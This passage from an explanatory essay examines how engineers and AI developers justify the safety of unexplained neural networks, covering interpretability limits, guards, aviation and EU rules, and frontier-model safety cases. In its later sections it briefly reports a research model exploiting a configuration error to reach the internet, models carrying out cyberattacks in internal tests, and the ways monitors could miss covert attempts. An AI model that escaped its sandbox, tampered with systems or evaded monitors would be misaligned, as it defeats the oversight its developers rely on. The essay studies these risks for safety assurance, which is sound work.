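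Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the advantage was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

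The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. With a budget equivalent to about 5,700 samples, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Plain sampling with the same budget would usually have estimated zero. The method also outperformed the alternatives for probabilities almost a hundred times lower.

But these are average errors over many random networks, so they do not bound the error for any particular network, and they apply only when the weights are random. Training selects weights because they work well together, so treating them as unrelated can give the wrong answer. A planted trigger is an extreme case of weights chosen to work together.

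Wu and colleagues suggest separating trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and they expect this to require a record of how training proceeded. The Alignment Research Center, in its own account of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares random networks to the "base case" of a proof by induction and expects the "inductive step" to trained networks to be much more difficult. The Center's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer networks. But one of the larger models in *AlgZoo*, the Center's collection of tiny trained models, has just 432 parameters, and the Center would consider matching sampling on that model a major breakthrough.

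Wu and colleagues conjecture that, given the training record, reasoning from a network's structure can always match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour. They accept that this is a bold claim. It would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without playing a game. Even if the conjecture is true, such reasoning need not provide an explanation that a person can follow. The 2026 method makes much better use of the weights than sampling does, but it produces only numbers and doesn't explain what the network is doing.

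### How much can researchers explain in late 2026?

No large language model has a complete mechanistic explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" and notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

Researchers can extract many recognisable features from large models, usually with a replacement network that imitates part of the model using a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, reconstructs the model's internal state from such features. Barez and colleagues list several common problems with these autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

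The features can also change when the meaning of a sentence does not. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the least stable layer, roughly 8 or 9 of the 20 remained for an autoencoder on GPT-2, and about 15 for one on the newer Gemma 2 2B. After a full paraphrase, about 2 remained for GPT-2 and about 10 for Gemma. In one example, the features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

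Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. To separate the model's instability from the explanation's, Ladner and Althoff used formal verification to bound how far the replacement network could differ from the part of the model it imitates. The gap grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that the differences there were real. Retraining one autoencoder cut the proven bound by about 90%, but the verifier still could not guarantee that more than 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would remain.

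Even these proofs cover one layer at a time. Verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff used sampled paraphrases to build the set of possible internal states at each layer.

Another kind of explanation is a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) run an image classifier's circuit alongside the full network and prove that their outputs stay close throughout a region of inputs. Circuits that researchers had found by sampling could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the image. An explanation checked only on samples therefore has the same weakness as a model checked that way, and the remedy was a worst-case bound.

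### Does a partial explanation give any assurance?

Someone who prefers bounds can correctly reply that a partial explanation gives no guarantee either. Even an explanation that covers almost everything can leave too much room for error. Suppose the warehouse cart's distance estimates have a standard deviation of 2 metres, and an explanation accounts for 99% of their variance. The unexplained part has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If nothing else is known about that part, Cantelli's inequality requires a margin of 200 metres to guarantee that the chance of a larger error is at most one in a million.

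Explanations are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If researchers discover that part of the cart's network responds only to a narrow band of brightness, engineers can set a lamp to that level and see the 5-metre error. The test confirms the fault, so they no longer have to trust the explanation. If the researchers find no such part, the engineers learn much less, because one may exist among the parts that nobody has explained.

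An explanation can also improve the statement that a verifier is asked to prove. In the example of the two scores, the verifier caught the bad model only because somebody had let *v* vary from 0 to 1. An engineer who saw that *v* was always 0 in the data might reasonably have fixed it at 0, and the verifier would then have passed both models. Knowing that one of the models responds to *v* would be a good reason to let it vary.

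## What do certifiers accept when a component stays unexplained?

Engineers put software they could not explain into critical systems long before neural networks. A carmaker might buy an operating system without seeing its source code, or inherit a program whose developers kept no records. Safety engineers limited how much the rest of the system depended on such components, and Bloomfield and Rushby would treat neural networks similarly. Aviation guidance and EU law both allow this approach. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because a simple device can seldom detect the model's mistakes.

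### How much credit the network gets

A component gets credit in a safety case when the argument relies on its good behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from full credit to no credit. A network gets full credit because its developers have trained, tested and restricted it carefully. If it gets no credit, the top claim has to hold however badly the network behaves.

They give the network little or no credit because they doubt that anyone can yet understand one well enough to rule out faults, and they call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. They rely mainly on fault tolerance, catching errors before they cause harm. A guard checks the network's behaviour while the system runs, and a backup built in a different way can take over where stopping would be dangerous. A narrow operational domain reduces the number of situations the guard and backup have to handle.

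Fault tolerance works only if somebody can define an error precisely enough for the guard to detect it. That is fairly easy for a cart that must not hit people.

### A guard that carries the claim

The warehouse cart's earlier safety case gave the network some credit, because it relied on both the network and the laser scanner to reach its target of one failure in a million encounters. Suppose the engineers now give the network none. The scanner cuts the power and applies the brakes whenever anything comes within stopping distance, whatever the network outputs. It can let the cart down in three ways:

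- **The scanner is dead and nobody has noticed.** Such faults occur once in ten million hours, and a self-test at the start of each eight-hour shift finds them. A fault lasts four hours on average before the next test, so the chance that the scanner is dead at any moment is 10⁻⁷ × 4, or 4 × 10⁻⁷.
- **The scanner works but misses the person.** The engineers put this at 3 × 10⁻⁷.
- **The relay that applies the brakes sticks.** They put this at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

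The chance that at least one of these events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, 9 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the target. Unlike the earlier product, this sum is a valid upper bound even if the events are related. The calculation doesn't involve the network, so the bound holds even if the network contains a dormant trigger.

The second figure is the hardest to support. Testing alone would take about 10 million encounters without a miss, so the engineers would use physics instead. If the scanner detects any surface that reflects at least 2% of its light, they can measure how much light work clothes reflect and find out how often someone wears anything darker. The safety case still depends on explaining how the scanner works, though not the unexplained component.

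The network must also be unable to interfere with the guard. If it could raise the cart's speed beyond what the stopping distance allows, or switch the scanner off, the calculation would be invalid. The guard's drawback is that the scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, so it stops the cart for both.

### When failures have a common cause

Many guards cannot achieve a failure rate of one in a million encounters on their own, so engineers are tempted to count on the network for some of the risk reduction. Suppose the network and a cheaper scanner each fail in one encounter in a thousand. Some of those failures come from conditions that disable both, such as steam, and the rest are independent.

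| Share of each device's failures that disable both | Joint failures per million encounters |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| All | 1,000 |

If only a tenth of the failures are shared, the combined system's failure rate is about a hundred times the product of the separate rates. But even in the last row, the joint rate is no higher than the scanner's own failure rate. A safety case that gives the network no credit already assumes this worst case.

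Engineers can estimate how often both devices fail together by collecting encounters in which the network failed and checking whether the scanner detected the person. If the scanner detected the person in all of 100 such encounters, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 3% of the encounters where the network fails. Combined with the network's failure rate of one in a thousand, this supports a joint failure rate of about 30 in a million. Supporting a joint rate of one in a million would require about 3,000 network failures, and collecting those would take as many encounters as testing the two devices together.

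Separate failure rates also leave out accidents in which every component works as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many serious failures to unexpected interactions of this kind, citing the Chernobyl accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as examples. In the warehouse, the scanner might correctly stop one cart so abruptly that the cart behind runs into it.

### Guards that need learned perception

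Suppose the cart has to push through hanging plastic curtains. The laser scanner would stop it every time, so the guard needs a camera and a network that can tell a curtain from a person. Testing might support a failure rate of one in a thousand for that network, which is a thousand times higher than the target. The guard's network may also fail on the same images as the main network, particularly if the developers trained both on the same photographs.

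Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need learned perception, and look for ways to rely on it less. One is to add a simpler guard that checks the first, and to repeat this until the last guard is a conventional device that engineers can fully assure. Another is to use a very small operational domain, which they call a micro-ODD.

Suppose the camera guard fails once in 100 encounters in dim light and once in 100,000 in bright light, and a tenth of encounters are dim. Its overall failure rate is about one in a thousand, almost entirely because of the dim encounters. The engineers add a light meter that stops the cart in dim light and fails to do so one time in a thousand. If the two devices fail independently, the rate becomes:

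0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

The light meter is very cheap and gives a hundredfold improvement, but the result is still ten times short of the target. Supporting the figure for bright light would also take about 300,000 failure-free tests. The meter helps only because somebody already knew that dim light was the problem.

### What aviation asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out what it expects from developers in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with one (Level 2), and leaves more advanced automation for later. EASA describes the objectives as usable but not yet definitive. Its test cases include a camera-based landing aid and an automatic taxiing system.

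Reviewers of conventional aircraft software can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but they cannot trace requirements to a neural network's weights. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, a planned set of activities to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The developer must show that the data are correct and represent the operational domain, and that the trained component performs as required on new inputs and under disturbances. A formal proof like those for ACAS Xu could be part of this evidence.

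EASA defines explainability as giving people understandable and relevant information about how the system produces its results. Developers and accident investigators need different information from pilots, so the paper covers the two groups in separate chapters. For a landing aid, the pilot's explanation might be an outline around the part of the picture that the network identified as the runway, which is far less than a mechanistic explanation.

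Explanations for the pilot and evidence from training and testing can't really replace each other. An outline around the runway doesn't show that the training data included enough fog, and a pilot can't tell from good results in fog which answer to distrust. If the two together leave too much risk, EASA's framework provides for further mitigation, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup. An applicant can therefore partly make up for a missing explanation through the design of the whole system, much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. EASA also reports that some applicants are moving towards knowledge-based AI, which uses explicit rules and facts instead of learned weights, because of the agency's high safety standards.

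EASA is now turning the paper into regulation. In its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA plans a general framework first and then changes to the rules for particular parts of aviation. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing a companion standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning.

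### What the EU AI Act requires

EASA's proposals respond to a part of the EU AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of machinery. Three of its articles bear most directly on opaque models:

| Article | Main requirement | Does it set a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider runs a risk management process throughout the system's life, judges the remaining risk acceptable, and tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand | No, the thresholds must suit the system's purpose |
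| 13 | The system is transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly, and the instructions state its accuracy | No |
| 15 | The system has an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No |

Article 9 of the Act requires a number but lets the provider choose it, whereas Levy and Perl want a public authority to set it. Article 13 does not require a mechanistic explanation. The instructions must cover any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". Under Article 15, providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, so a guarded system fits the law well.

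Nuclear regulators have been less specific. In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which recommend starting from existing safety engineering and set no failure rate for AI components.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier developers also combine an opaque component with protections around it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes training a model to behave as intended and adding monitoring and access controls that should limit the harm even if the training fails. The paper outlines how these two lines of defence could be combined into a safety case.

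OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

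In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection for research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI also has teams of its models try to escape their isolated training environments. It does not claim those environments are impossible to breach, and in September its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

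Unlike the models in that incident, the warehouse cart's network never searches for a way around the scanner, so it makes sense to give the scanner a failure probability based on faults and dark clothing. A capable model may find the one weakness in its guard, even if random inputs would almost never expose it. The relevant figure is then closer to a worst case, and a failed escape attempt shows only that those models did not find a way out that time.

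Developers mostly rely on tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests, simulated deployment on the company's internal coding traffic, and outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The simulated deployment is closest to what a statistician would ask for, since its inputs come from real use, though only by OpenAI's own staff. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) openly acknowledges how much depends on the choice of tests. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests designed by people.

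### Verbal ratings and numerical limits

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm partly in numbers, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI says it also estimates the probability of harm, but its rules for accepting the remaining risk set no maximum probability. They refer to "appropriate safety margins" and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Without a maximum probability, the severity figures do not limit the risk.

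Under the framework, OpenAI treats a model's performance in a one-off capability test as a lower limit on what it can do, and has treated models as dangerous when it could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold. This caution is useful because it requires evidence that a model is below the threshold, but the framework doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to a conventional safety case. Its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) has eight main claims, several with subclaims. The claims use words such as "unlikely" and "low" instead of numbers. For example, the report rates severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and if it exists, catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

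Such phrases are difficult to combine. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 80%, the chance of unmitigated harm is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%. If they mean 5% and 60%, it is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. Two careful readers could therefore accept the same wording but estimate risks that differ by a factor of ten.

The first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports several of the others. Anthropic argues for low risk partly from experience with earlier models and from its alignment tests. If the first claim is wrong, models may be able to hide their behaviour, which would make both kinds of evidence much weaker at once. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities than expected among the report's limitations.

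Another part of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to cause serious harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of detection, the chance that ten attempts all go undetected is about one in a thousand. But if the monitors cannot detect a particular kind of attempt at all, repeating it does not make detection any more likely.

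Verbal ratings can still change with the evidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", relying on alignment audits, monitoring and security controls. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks by three models during internal tests. The change was in the right direction, but outsiders cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

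Outside reviewers have found faults in these arguments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that the risk from models automating AI research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. One of the main pieces of evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

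The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that outsiders can verify much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make standardised claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. This seems a fair criticism of the verbal ratings, though a critic can at least use the numbered claims in Anthropic's report to say which step is weak.

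The reviews also depend on terms the developers set. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that, at certain capability thresholds, developers across the industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company does not commit to doing so unconditionally or alone.
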